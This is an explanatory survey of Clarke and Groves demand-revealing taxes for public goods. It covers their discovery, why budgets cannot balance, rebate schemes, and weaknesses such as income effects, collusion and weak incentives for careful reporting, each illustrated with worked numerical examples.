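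With three policies, the argument applies to one pair at a time. If voter 1 detests B so much that an efficient government would never choose it, only A and C remain possible. The other voters favour C by 30, so voter 1's tax must be 30 higher for A than for C. Repeating this for every pair fixes all the differences between the taxes. Only an amount common to all three is left undetermined, and this is the free term.

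This step relies on people being able to have any values. It does not work if everyone's marginal value must fall smoothly as the quantity rises, because nobody with such a schedule could strongly dislike every quantity except two. Holmström's result covers this case. It requires that a smooth path, passing only through possible values, connect any two possible sets of values.

Suppose Ann's marginal value is a − y, where a can be anything from 7 to 10, and Ben and Cat are as before. The efficient quantity is then (a + 2)/3. If a rises by a tiny amount, Ann's y units become worth more to her by y times that amount. Her honest report also changes slightly, but this has practically no effect on her gain because her old report was already the best she could send. Her gain therefore grows at the rate y as a rises, which adds up to 10.5 between a = 7 and a = 10. In Clarke's scheme, her gain goes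 from 4.5 to 15, as this predicts.

Any other scheme that always supplies the efficient quantity and makes telling the truth a dominant strategy must produce the same increase of 10.5, because the quantities are the same. It can make Ann richer or poorer by an amount that does not depend on a. This amount is again a free term.

Other taxes can also work if there are gaps between the possible values. Suppose everybody knew that A was worth either 0 or 30 to voter 1. The government could then charge 25 for A instead of 20, and voter 1 would still pay if A was worth 30 to them and refuse if it was worth 0. In practice a government rarely knows that values in between are impossible, so the exception matters little.

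The result means that a designer who wants efficiency, dominant-strategy truth and another property, such as a balanced budget, can adjust only the free terms. Mackenzie and Trudeau use this to study auctions of identical items, such as public housing flats, where the bids determine how many the seller builds and each bidder wants at most one. They look for free terms that return some of the auction's profit to the bidders without making any bidder envy another. When there are at least three different marginal costs, they find ways to do this that benefit losing bidders as well as winners. The ordinary version of the tax is the best for the seller.

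### Separate discoveries

Three economists found the idea independently while working on different problems. The first was William Vickrey of Columbia University, who was studying markets with too few traders. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey (1961) took up Abba Lerner's suggestion that a state agency could make such markets efficient by buying the whole supply of a commodity and reselling it. To find the right price, the agency would need to know the traders' supply and demand curves, but traders who expected their reports to affect the price would understate their supply or demand.

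Vickrey's agency removes this temptation by paying sellers more than the market price. For each unit, a seller receives the price that would have prevailed if he had stopped supplying at that unit. Suppose that buyers together want 12 − p units at a price of p, and that each of two sellers would supply p units. The market price is then 4, and each seller supplies four units. If one of them had stopped at r units, the price would have been 6 − r/2. His price per unit therefore falls from 6 to 4 over his four units, and he receives 20 in all instead of the 16 he would get at the market price. His four units add exactly 20 to everyone else's gains. The agency treats buyers similarly, charging them less than the market price.

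The agency therefore always runs a deficit, whereas Clarke's taxes always cover the cost. A seller brings goods that the others would not otherwise have, so he benefits them and the agency has to pay him for it. But Ann's report can only move the quantity away from what Ben and Cat would have chosen, so it never benefits them.

Vickrey thought it "highly doubtful" that anyone could justify carrying out the scheme in full. Taxes to cover the deficit would do damage elsewhere, and the method favoured large firms and gave small ones a reason to merge. For auctions of a single object, he recommended that the highest sealed bid should win but that the winner should pay only the second-highest bid. This payment is the Clarke tax, because it equals what the others lose by the winner's taking part. With bids of 10, 8 and 6, the winner pays 8, since the object would otherwise have gone to the bidder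 who values it at 8. Vickrey had not applied his discovery to public goods, and according to Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, economists largely ignored it for a decade.

Tideman and Tullock write that Clarke and Groves knew neither Vickrey's work nor each other's. A second paper by Clarke, from 1972, dealt with choices between separate options, but Tideman and Tullock found its treatment cryptic.

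Groves started from the problem of the head of an organisation who depends on information from subordinates. He wrote a technical report at Berkeley in 1969 on the incentive role of prices in a team, presented an early version of his main paper at a congress in Cambridge, England, in 1970, and published it as *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973). The paper models a conglomerate, meaning a firm or planned economy whose divisions are linked only through the head's decisions, such as how to divide a scarce resource. A division that wants more of the resource has a reason to send the head false information.

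Groves compares two familiar ways of paying people. The head of the organisation could pay a wage to those who make the right decisions and fire the rest, but would have to know what the right decisions were. Giving everyone a share of the total profit requires little information, but everybody loses when one person performs badly. In Groves's scheme, a division keeps its own profit and also receives the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make, judging by their messages, minus a constant. Each manager then wants what is best for the whole organisation, and one manager's poor decisions do not affect another's pay.

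Suppose the head of a firm has one machine to assign, which would earn 30 in the first division and 20 in the second. If both managers are honest, the first division gets the machine, and the second manager is credited with the 30 it earns there. If the second manager claims that it would earn 40 in their own division, they get the machine but make only 20 with it and receive no credit from the first division, so the lie costs them 10.

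Groves proved that each manager does best by sending honest messages and making good decisions as long as the other managers do the same, so this behavior is a Nash equilibrium. He also noted that one can read the payments as prices for the resource. These prices generally differ between divisions, as they would if a monopolist charged each customer a different amount. If all the divisions are alike, they face the same price schedule, with a quantity discount.

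Groves and Martin Loeb then studied public goods for firms in *Incentives and public inputs* (1975). d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe its model in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*. A central agency buys an input that every firm in a group can use at once, such as a flood barrier that protects a row of factories. The firms report how much revenue they would earn at each level of the input, and the agency picks the level at which total reported revenue exceeds the cost by the most. Each firm then receives the other firms' reported revenue, minus the whole cost of the input and minus a free term. This is the Groves tax with the cost shares already cancelled out.

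d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe the result as a Nash equilibrium, but a demanding one, because honesty has to be best for each firm whatever the other firms' true revenues are. Since any report that another firm sends could have been its true one, this amounts to making truth a dominant strategy. The model also suits the assumption of no income effects unusually well. A firm that cares only about profit puts the same money value on the input whether its tax is large or small.

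## The money left over and when the budget can balance

Under Clarke's scheme the three neighbours pay 50 for a good that costs 48, because the Clarke taxes come on top of cost shares that already cover it. Handing the 2 back in equal parts would give Ann a reason to lie, because her rebate would depend on the size of the excess, which she can influence. If she overstates her values by 1.5, the neighbours get 4.5 units instead of four. She loses 0.375 from the wrong quantity, but the excess rises from 2 to 3.875 and her third of the increase is 0.625, so she gains 0.25 by lying. Cat can gain the same amount by understating her values by 1.5. If both keep adjusting to each other, Ann ends up overstating by 2 and Cat understating by 2. In this example the two lies offset each other and output stays at four, but each person's best report now depends on what the others report.

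Tideman and Tullock therefore wanted to waste the money or give it to people who had no vote. They suggested that two communities could swap their excess revenues, so that each received a sum its own citizens could not affect. They also thought equal sharing would do little harm with more than about 100 voters, because one vote would then hardly ever change the excess. Clarke mentions in a footnote that the government could instead estimate the excess and pay it out before anyone reports. Nobody can influence a payment that is already fixed, but the government has to bear the forecasting error. If it paid the neighbours 2 in advance and they turned out to have identical tastes, there would be no excess and the budget would be 2 short.

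### Why the free terms cannot balance the budget

Only Groves taxes both make honesty a dominant strategy and produce the efficient quantity, so the budget can balance only if their free terms can be chosen to balance it. In *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, Holmström (1979) called his uniqueness theorem a negative result for this reason.

Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding whether to build a footbridge. After paying a cost share, each either gains 10 from the bridge or loses 30. They could have other values, but the four combinations of these are enough to show the problem. Under the Groves formula, the taxes cover the cost exactly if the two free terms add up to the total net value of the decision.

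| Ann | Ben | Decision | Free terms must add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| gains 10 | gains 10 | build | 20 |
| gains 10 | loses 30 | don't build | 0 |
| loses 30 | gains 10 | don't build | 0 |
| loses 30 | loses 30 | don't build | 0 |

Ann's free term can depend only on Ben's report, so it takes one value when Ben gains and another when he loses. Ben's free term likewise has two possible values. The top and bottom rows together use each of these four numbers once, so the four numbers must add up to 20. The two middle rows also use each of them once, but there they must add up to 0, so no free terms can satisfy all four rows.

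The same argument works for larger groups. With three people there are eight cases, and in each the free terms must add up to twice the total net value. That sum is 60 if everyone gains and 0 otherwise. The cases can be split into two sets, according to whether an even or odd number of people lose. Changing Ann's report moves a case to the other set but leaves her free term the same. The same holds for the other two people, so every free term appears equally often in both sets. The free terms in the two sets must therefore have the same total, but balancing the budget requires totals of 60 and 0.

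Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, credit different proofs of the impossibility to Leonid Hurwicz, to Green and Laffont, and to Mark Walker. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that for a broad class of problems, including the allocation of public goods, any scheme that nobody can manipulate misses the optimum "virtually everywhere", however its free terms are chosen. The quantity may be right, but money leaves the group that could have made every citizen better off.

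### When everyone's schedule has the same slope

The proof assumes that people's values can take very different forms. Ann, Ben and Cat differ only in how much they would pay for the first sliver of the good, and their marginal values all fall by 1 per unit. If the government knows this in advance, it can balance the budget.

Subtracting the assigned price of 4 from the neighbours' intercepts of 10, 8 and 6 gives net intercepts of 6, 4 and 2. The largest total gain is the square of their sum divided by 6, or 144/6 = 24. When this square is multiplied out, each term involves the intercepts of one or two people, never all three. The government can therefore put each of these terms into the free term of someone whose intercept it does not contain. With only Ann and Ben, there would be no third person whose free term could include the product of their intercepts. Laffont and Maskin proved that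 balancing the budget is impossible for two people whenever each can always change the quantity slightly.

The excess splits up in the same way. It equals one-twelfth of the sum of the squared gaps between the net intercepts of each pair of neighbours, or (4 + 16 + 4)/12 = 2. The part that comes from the gap between Ann and Ben can go to Cat, but not to Ann or Ben.

| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
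| Bill under Clarke's scheme | 17 | 16 | 17 | 50 |
| Gap between the other two | 2 | 4 | 2 | |
| Rebate (gap squared, divided by 12) | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Final tax | 16.67 | 14.67 | 16.67 | 48 |
| Net gain | 15.33 | 9.33 | −0.67 | 24 |

Ben gets the most back because the other two differ the most from each other. Cat still loses because balancing the budget does not correct her assigned price. The taxes add up to the cost whether or not people report their true intercepts.

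Laffont and Maskin credit Groves and Loeb with discovering this exception for three or more people. Their own test, which applies to any family of schedules, is whether the largest total gain can be written as a sum of terms that each leave somebody out. A family fails the test if, for example, people agree on what the first small amount of the good is worth but differ in how fast its value falls. The total gain is then a fraction with the sum of everyone's parameters in the denominator, which cannot be split into terms that each leave somebody out.

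After trying several other families, they conjectured that parallel straight lines were the only interesting case that allowed balance, but there are others. If each person's marginal value is a constant minus the square root of y, the total gain is proportional to the cube of the sum of the constants. When the cube is expanded, each term involves at most three people, so a group of four or more can balance its budget. Later theorems show that the range of suitable schedules widens as the group grows.

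People's slopes may differ, but the government must know them. Suppose Ann's marginal value is 12 − 1.5y, but the government assumes a slope of 1 and lets her report only an intercept. Her best report is 10 if Ben and Cat are honest and about 10.9 if they understate by a total of 6, so no single report is best for her whatever the others do. If the government lets her report her slope as well, the total gain becomes a fraction of the kind that fails the test.

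### How large the excess is

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much money is left over. In a larger town where a third of the people have Ann's values, a third Ben's and a third Cat's, and a unit costs 4 per head, the efficient quantity is still four units. With three people the excess is 2, or 4.2% of the cost. With 300 people the excess falls to 1.34 while the cost rises to 4,800, so the excess is only 0.03% of the cost. Each person's report now moves the quantity so little that the triangles in Tideman and Tullock's diagram almost vanish.

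Clarke had a formula for this. If n people take part, and the derived price of each differs from the assigned price by a proportion D, the excess as a share of the cost is

(D²/2)/(n − 1).

With eleven people and a difference of 10%, the excess is 0.05%. The formula assumes that a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity each person wants by 1%, and that D is the same for everyone. The 10% illustrates how well a government might guess and is not an estimate. Ann's and Cat's derived prices are 50% away from their assigned prices, and eleven people with gaps that large would pay an excess of 1.25%.

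Tideman and Tullock applied similar reasoning to the United States. They assumed that a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity demanded by about 2%, and that the typical error in a person's share of the cost is no larger than the average share. Under these assumptions, the whole country's Clarke taxes add up to roughly one person's ordinary tax bill. For the annual federal budget of the mid-1970s, they estimated a total of about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person.

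Their assumption about errors is less safe than they suggest, but the conclusion would hold even if the errors were much larger. If a federal programme were worth something to only one citizen in 100, and everyone had the same assigned price, the average squared error would be about 99 times as large as they allowed for, but the total would still be only about $200,000.

*Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax* (Sinn 1986) gives more exact conditions under which the tax's share of total spending goes to zero as the population grows. Demand must not become ever more sensitive to price, nobody's marginal value can come close to the whole marginal cost, and the relative spread of assigned prices and of marginal values must grow more slowly than the square root of the population. Sinn also corrects a common misreading of Tideman and Tullock, that every person's error must be smaller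 than the average share. Large errors do no harm as long as they are rare.

The condition on the spread fails when one participant receives a fixed share of the benefit however many others there are. Suppose a shipping company receives 30% of the benefit of a harbour wall and is assigned the same tiny price as each townsperson. Under Sinn's formula, the company's Clarke tax is about 6% of the cost of the wall if the townspeople's demand changes in proportion to price. This tax does not shrink as the town grows, so the town would have to assign the company a higher price to reduce it.

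These estimates all concern a quantity that can change in small steps. A yes-or-no decision can produce a much larger excess when the result is close. Suppose 100 people would each pay 10 towards a project that costs 1,000. After paying, fifty would gain 9 each, 49 would lose 9 each and one would lose 8. The project goes ahead with a total gain of 1. If any one winner had not reported, the others would have rejected the project by 8, so each of the fifty pays a Clarke tax of 8. The excess is 400, which is 40% of the project's cost and 400 times the total gain.

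Such near ties are rare in large groups. Green and Laffont proved that when a group chooses from a limited list of projects, the expected total of the Clarke taxes goes to zero as the number of people grows. Rafael Rob extended the result to more general distributions of values in *Asymptotic Efficiency of the Demand Revealing Mechanism* (1982). This holds only if people on average clearly favour or oppose the project. If the average net value is exactly zero, the expected tax per person shrinks but the total grows with the square root of the population. For a million people whose net values are typically about $100 above or below zero, the total is about $20,000, or two cents each.

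### Rebates that keep people honest

The excess is trivial for a national budget, but a club, a block of flats or a group of firms may care about it. Such a group can return part of the money without giving anyone a reason to misreport if each person's rebate depends only on what the others report.

Martin Bailey proposed a rule of this kind in 1997. Each person receives an equal share of the excess that would have arisen without that person's report. Without Ann's report, Ben and Cat choose three units and pay Clarke taxes of 0.5 each, so Ann receives a third of the total of 1, or 1/3. By the same method Ben gets 4/3 and Cat 1/3. These rebates balance the budget exactly, and Bailey's rule does the same for any group of three or more people with parallel schedules.

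In other cases the rebates can add up to more than the government collects. Suppose three people have net values of 10, −9 and 100 for a bridge. They build it, and no one person's report changes that decision, so nobody pays a tax. But without the third person, the first would have paid 9, so the third person is owed one-third of that, or 3. The first person is also owed 3, because without them the third would have paid 9, and the government is 6 short.

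Ruggiero Cavallo's 2006 rule prevents deficits. Instead of leaving a person out, the government works out the smallest excess that could arise given the others' reports, whatever that person might say, and returns an equal share of it to that person. The excess can never be below this figure, so the rebates never add up to more than the actual excess. In the bridge example all the rebates are zero. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cat, they are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, which add up to half the excess.

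Cavallo's rule works best in auctions. With bids of 10, 8 and 6 for one object, the winner pays 8 and the three bidders get back 6.67 in total. The amount not returned shrinks towards zero as more bidders join. Hervé Moulin, and separately Guo and Conitzer, then looked for the best rebates in auctions of several identical items. They judged each rule by the share of the total value that participants keep in the worst case. Researchers have since found optimal rules for several kinds of auction, with any number of bidders. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to search for rebate formulas.

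Returning the leftover money is much harder for public projects than for auctions. The result of an auction depends on a few high bids, so the government can usually work out the price without any one person's bid. But whether to build a bridge depends on the sum of everyone's reports, so leaving out one report can change the decision.

*Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Guo, 2023) used small neural networks to represent the free term. Guo used an exact optimisation method to find the values for which each network did worst, then trained the networks on those cases. For three people, the method rediscovered the best possible guarantee, two-thirds, with a simpler formula. Suppose a bridge costs 30, one person values it at 30 and the other two do not want it at all. Under the Clarke tax, the first person pays 30 and the others pay 10 each,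 which leaves an excess of 20. Guo's rule gives the other two 5 back each, which halves the excess.

For four people, four earlier schemes guaranteed 0.333, 0.459, 0.600 and 0.625 in turn. Guo raised this to two-thirds and reached five-sevenths for five people, both within 0.0001 of a known upper limit. Guo also showed that testing rules on random cases overstates their guarantees. For one ten-person rule with a true guarantee of 0.685, testing on 10,000 random cases gave an estimate of 0.765.

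These guarantees are weaker than they sound because they compare the money lost with the whole value of the outcome, including the money people keep if they do not build. In the bridge example, the bridge is worth exactly what it costs, so the three people are 10 worse off than if they had never voted, even though the rule meets its two-thirds guarantee.

For large groups, the best guarantee that held for all possible values used to be just over one-half. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, proved that it can approach 100% as the group grows, settling a question open since 2012. The ideal rebate depends on how far the reported total falls short of the cost, but the government may not use that total because it includes the person's own report. Guo's rule replaces that report with one drawn from the other people's reports, averaged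 over all possible draws. The error in this estimate is a known function of the total, so the rule can estimate and correct it in the same way, then do the same for the error in the correction, and so on. A small extra charge, which also depends only on the others' reports, covers any remaining deficit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof, which Guo then reworked with AI assistance.

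The result matters more for theory than for budgets, because the guarantee rises extremely slowly as the group grows. For a million people, Guo's formula guarantees only about 26%, and the older rule is better until the group exceeds 100 trillion people. The best rule for any group of six or more is still unknown.

A government that cares about the waste may do better to give up on always making the efficient choice. Theorists have studied committees that must accept or reject a proposal, looking for the best rule that treats members alike and gives them no reason to lie. They have shown that, under fairly ordinary assumptions about how values are distributed, this rule is a qualified majority vote with no payments. The committee sometimes makes the wrong choice but never loses money.

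### What it takes to return everything

Two papers from 2026 examine what a government would need to balance the budget exactly without giving up honesty or the efficient quantity. Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, lets the government announce two sets of bills and choose between them after the reports, based on an outside event that nobody can predict or control. For example, Ann, Ben and Cat's bills could be 17, 15 and 16 in one set and 15, 16 and 17 in the other, both adding up to 48. In the first set Ann pays her full Clarke bill and Ben and Cat share the excess, and in the second Ann gets all of the excess. If each neighbour looks only at the worse of their two bills, they still face their Clarke bills and have no reason to lie.

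The scheme works only if people are that pessimistic. If Ann thinks the second set has an even chance of being used, she expects to receive half the excess and does best to overstate her values by 3. Odahara proves that when people know the exact odds, and every set of bills has some chance of being used, this method can balance the budget only with taxes that already balanced it.

Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much the government must know in advance about the total gain if it also wants nobody to lose by taking part. To balance the budget exactly, it must know the exact total gain, which is much of what it is asking the neighbours to reveal. If it knows that their total gain is 24, it can set every free term at 16. The taxes are then 24, 16 and 8, and each neighbour gains 8. If it knows only that the total gain lies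 between 18 and 27, it can set every free term at 18. If the total gain is in fact 24, each neighbour gains 6 and 6 is left over. Nakamura proves that less precise information would not be enough in either case.

Most economists have tried to balance the budget by giving up the requirement that telling the truth be a dominant strategy. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes schemes that balance the budget by relying on people's beliefs about one another, and others that balance it in a Nash equilibrium.

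## Income effects, coalitions and the effort of reporting

In 1977 *Public Choice* published a debate about how well taxes like Clarke's would work. Groves and Ledyard, in *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, listed five defects. The taxes waste money by collecting a surplus, they can bankrupt people, and the process may be unstable. Some individuals can manipulate it, and coalitions can do so even without income effects. Tideman and Tullock (1977) replied that none of these defects was serious enough to rule the taxes out. They thought it was a worse defect that people have too little reason to report their values carefully, but added that every method of collective choice has this problem. Groves and Ledyard answered that nobody had yet shown the taxes to be better than the alternatives, and called for more theory and evidence.

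The surplus is negligible in a large group. The other complaints need a closer look.

### When honesty depends on the tax

If what a public good is worth to people depends on how much money they have left, they need to know their tax before they can report its worth. But the Clarke tax depends on what everyone else reports.

Suppose Ann has 37 to spend on everything, and her marginal value is proportional to the money she has left after tax. It is 10 − y when she has 20 left and half that when she has 10. If Ben and Cat report their usual schedules, Ann pays 17 for four units and has 20 left. Her marginal value and her derived price are both 6 at four units, so 10 − y was the right schedule for her to report.

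Now suppose that Ben's and Cat's reports add up to 8 − y/2 instead of 14 − 2y. If Ann again reports 10 − y, she still gets four units at a derived price of 6. But the others would have wanted none of the good without her report, so her Clarke tax is 4 instead of 1. She pays 20 and has only 17 left, so her marginal value is 5.1, below the derived price. She would do better with about 3.7 units, where her marginal value and her derived price are both about 5.9. To be best in both cases, her schedule would have to pass through 5.9 at 3.7 units and 6 at four units. No schedule that falls as the quantity rises can do that, so Ann has no report that is best whatever the others send.

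Tideman and Tullock called this "a very slight conceptual problem". Ann knows in advance what her assigned share of any quantity will cost. Only the Clarke tax is uncertain, and in a large group it is tiny, so the government can tell people to report based on their best guess. The example supports their view, since Ann's Clarke tax takes more than a tenth of her money in the second case, yet sending 10 − y leaves her only about 0.12 worse off than the best possible report.

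The more awkward consequence is that people can influence each other's reports. Ann could send a schedule that is still 6 at four units but falls by 5 per unit instead of 1. The quantity would stay the same, but Cat's Clarke tax would drop from 1 to 1/3. If Cat felt richer and raised her report, Ann's price would fall. Cat's new report would also change Ben's tax, which might lead him to revise his report, and so on. This is one way the manipulation and instability on Groves and Ledyard's list could arise. Collecting sealed reports once would prevent it, but people would then have to guess their taxes.

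### Taxes that people cannot pay

Sinn points out that the Clarke tax ignores what a person can afford. If Ann, Ben and Cat have assigned prices of 2, 4 and 6, Cat's bill for four units is 28. On her menu, y units cost 36 − 6y + y², which is never less than 27. If Cat has only 25, she cannot pay her bill, whatever she reports.

Her ordinary share of the cost accounts for 24 of that bill, and the Clarke tax adds 4. A government would avoid most bankruptcies by basing assigned prices on income, as it does with other taxes.

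People who value an outcome highly but have little cash are harder to deal with. Suppose a town wants to replace a house with a park. The house is worth 300,000 to its owner, and the park is worth 100,000 to everyone else. The efficient choice is to keep the house, but if the owner reports 300,000, she has to pay a Clarke tax of 100,000. If she can raise only 50,000, she dare not report more than that, and the town builds the park. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, describes advising a bidder who valued a broadcasting licence at $85 million but could finance a bid of only $65 million. The seller could not tell from the bidding that he valued it more highly. Rothkopf also cites a 2005 proof by Borgs and colleagues that auctions using Clarke's rule no longer ensure truthful bidding when bidders have budget limits.

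### Coalitions

In Tideman and Tullock's two-policy vote, voters 1 and 3 value policy A at 30 and 40, and voter 2 values policy B at 60. A wins, and voters 1 and 3 pay taxes of 20 and 30. If they agree to report 100 each, neither pays anything, because the other's 100 outweighs the 60 for B. A would win this way even if it were worth only 1 to each of them, and the three voters together would then be 58 worse off than under B.

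The agreement doesn't need enforcing. If voter 3 reports 100, voter 1 gets policy A free even if she reports honestly, so neither gains by breaking the deal. Rothkopf describes the same stability among colluding bidders in auctions. He also recounts the discovery that a bidder can get the same result alone by bidding under several names, and a voter who registered twice could do the same.

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no choice of the free terms in a Groves tax prevents coalitions from manipulating it, even if the government worries only about coalitions of one particular size. They credit an earlier proof for coalitions in general to Elaine Bennett and David Conn.

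The case of two people shows why. Suppose Ann and Ben pool their gains while a town decides whether to build a bridge. They have no reason to misreport only if their reports affect their joint tax solely through the town's decision. If the town doesn't build, their joint tax is the sum of their free terms. Ann's free term may depend on Ben's report, but for any two reports he might send, she could send one low enough to stop the bridge either way. The joint tax must be the same in both cases, so her free term cannot vary with his report, and by the same argument his cannot vary with hers. But if the town does build, the Groves formula subtracts each person's reported value from the other's tax. Every extra dollar that either of them claims then saves the pair a dollar, and the free terms cannot offset this because they are fixed.

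A government that knew exactly who was colluding with whom could tax each coalition as if it were one person. Without that knowledge, it matters how much coalitions can gain.

Members of a coalition run a risk if they don't know what people outside it will report. In Green and Laffont's example, a project is worth 1 each to two people and −3 to a third. If the two both claim 3, they get the project without paying any tax. But if the third person reports −5, the two each pay 2 for something worth 1 to them. Green and Laffont found that in a large population, the members of a coalition of n should all report the same amount, about n times their average true value. People who collude without talking to each other would therefore have to guess how many of them there are.

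Tideman and Tullock estimated how much coalition members gain when the government is choosing a quantity and each member reports as if they would receive the whole coalition's benefit. A member's gain grows with the square of the number of other members, and with the square of the gap between the member's value and assigned price. In a town of 3,000 with equal numbers of people like Ann, Ben and Cat, each with an assigned price of 4, ten colluding people with Ann's values would each gain about 0.05. Twenty would each gain about 0.21, or about 4 in total, but the wrong quantity would cost the town about 77.

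Unlike the two voters, these people have a reason to break their agreement. Exaggerating raises a member's own Clarke tax, so a member who reported honestly while the other nine kept exaggerating would gain about 0.10 instead of 0.05. Tideman and Tullock also thought coalitions would be harder to organise if people voted on several issues at once. They suspected the method is less vulnerable to coalitions than most kinds of voting.

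Green and Laffont showed that as the population grows, it becomes less likely that any small coalition can gain more than a given amount per member. "Small" means smaller than the sixth root of the population, which is ten people in a city of a million. For larger coalitions they relied on practical arguments that organising is expensive, members are tempted to defect, and wild exaggerations would give the coalition away. These arguments are weaker, because parties, unions and trade associations already exist and could recommend a figure to their members.

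Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, describe two ways in which coalitions defeat Groves taxes. In one, everyone colludes against the tax collector. If Ann understated her values by 2 and Cat overstated hers by 2, the neighbours would still get four units, but each would pay 16 and the excess of 2 would disappear.

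The other way arises when no one person can change the result. Bierbrauer and Hellwig consider a good that costs 4 per head and that each person values at 0, 3 or 10. Suppose 35 people value it at 10 and 65 value it at 3. The total is 545, which exceeds the cost of 400, so the government supplies the good and everybody pays 4. But the 65 each lose 1. If they all claim to value the good at 0, the reported total drops to 350 and the government doesn't supply it. None of the 65 could reverse that alone, and the other 35 each miss out on a gain of 6.

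Bierbrauer and Hellwig proved that a scheme that treats people alike can rule out such deals, whatever people believe about each other, only if it is a form of voting. Payments can depend only on how much of the good the government supplies. The government can count how many people favour each level but can't take account of how strongly they feel, so the scheme loses the Clarke tax's main advantage over majority rule. The government may still set the threshold below half, so that, for example, 35 votes out of 100 are enough.

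### Schemes that resist collusion

A government can avoid that drawback if it knows how likely people are to hold different values. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka 2026) explains the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, which Csóka developed with several colleagues. The mechanism goes through the reports one at a time. Whenever a report changes what another person can expect to gain, that person pays the reporter the amount of any increase, and the reporter compensates them for any loss.

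In Csóka's example, a project is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to each of three people, and it goes ahead if the total is positive. Before anyone reports, each person can expect to gain 3. If the first person reports −6, the project becomes less likely and the other two can expect only 2.5 each, so the first pays each of them 0.5. Payments between the participants always balance. To treat everybody alike, the scheme averages the payments over every possible order of reporting.

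The table shows the combined gains, after payments, of a person who values the project at −6 and one who values it at 10 when they collude and both claim 10.

| Third person's value | Clarke tax, pair honest | Clarke tax, pair lying | Csóka's scheme, pair honest | Csóka's scheme, pair lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The lie sometimes helps the pair and never hurts them under the Clarke tax, but it always costs them 1 in Csóka's scheme. An honest person there can expect to gain 3, whatever the others do. Three honest people can therefore expect 9 in total, which is the most the group can expect, so a coalition cannot gain at outsiders' expense. *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* (2026) adds that the scheme also works when people play it repeatedly.

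The guarantee is an average taken before people learn their own values, and its reliability depends on how accurate the government's probabilities are. The scheme in Csóka's *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) does not need these probabilities, but it can guarantee less. In one problem, where a group repeatedly decides who gets a single good, it secures about 87% of the highest possible total.

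### Why careful reporting hardly pays

Tideman and Tullock's sixth defect follows from the same arithmetic that makes the surplus vanish. In their diagram, the triangle for a person's gain from reporting is about the same size as the one for that person's Clarke tax, so the two shrink together. Ann gains 1.5 by sending a report when there are three neighbours, but less than 0.001 in the town of 3,000.

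Misreporting also becomes nearly free. If one person in the town exaggerates by 3 at every quantity, they lose 0.0015. But if everybody does, the town buys seven units instead of four, and people lose 4.5 each on average. The tax still gives people a reason to be honest, but it is so weak that habit, carelessness or a wish to make a point could easily outweigh it.

With a yes-or-no decision, a false report matters only if the others are almost evenly split. Suppose a project is worth $5 to someone who doesn't work this out and reports 0. This changes the result only if the others' total lies between −$5 and 0. If their values are typically about $10 above or below zero, the chance of this with 100 other people is about 2%, so the careless report costs 5 cents on average. With 10,000 others, it costs half a cent. Green and Laffont proved in *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing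 Process* (1977) that this expected cost always falls to zero as the group grows.

The effort of finding out one's own values also undermines the dominant strategy. Ann's answer matters less when more people make that effort, so whether it is worthwhile for her depends on how many others will make it. Rothkopf makes the same point about auctions in which bidders must spend money to estimate what an item is worth.

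### Asking only a sample

Green and Laffont proposed that the government apply the tax to a random sample and let the sample decide for everyone. Each person's answer then carries more weight. Potential colluders have trouble finding each other, and the government can give the surplus to people outside the sample without affecting anyone's incentives. But the sample may be unrepresentative, and its mistakes affect everyone.

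The best size for the sample depends on what it costs to ask people. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, used the version of the Groves tax with a free term of zero, in which the government pays each person the others' total reported value if the project goes ahead. They made the pessimistic assumption that all this money is lost. The payments grow with the square of the sample size n, while the expected loss from sampling error is proportional to N/n, where N is the population. Balancing the two gives a sample of roughly

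n = (N/4k)^(1/3).

Here k is the variance of the government's estimate of the average value divided by the variance of people's values, so it measures how unsure the government is compared with how much individuals differ. The best sample size therefore grows no faster than the cube root of the population.

Their simulation set k at 0.01 and assumed that the government had no idea beforehand whether the project was worthwhile. The best sample size was 238 for a population of one million and 1,300 for 100 million. In the larger population, the gain was 0.038 per head, compared with 0.040 if the government had known the true average. But if the government already leans clearly one way, sampling is worthwhile only in very large populations. When its estimate of the average was one standard deviation above zero, sampling was worthwhile for ten million people but not for one million.

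The cube-root rule depends on treating the payments as a loss. In their paper on imperfect information, Green and Laffont instead used the Clarke tax and counted only the effort of working out one's value. People who don't make the effort answer 0, which the government can recognise and ignore. If the effort required is uniformly distributed across people, a sample eight times as large yields only four times as many informed answers. Even so, the best sample is now a fixed fraction of the population. If the government couldn't tell guesses from considered answers, the best sample would stop growing once the population was large enough.

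Samples also have a bias that is hard to remove. The people who find it easiest to work out what public goods are worth to them may want different things from everyone else. The government could pay people for this effort, but it couldn't check that they had made it.

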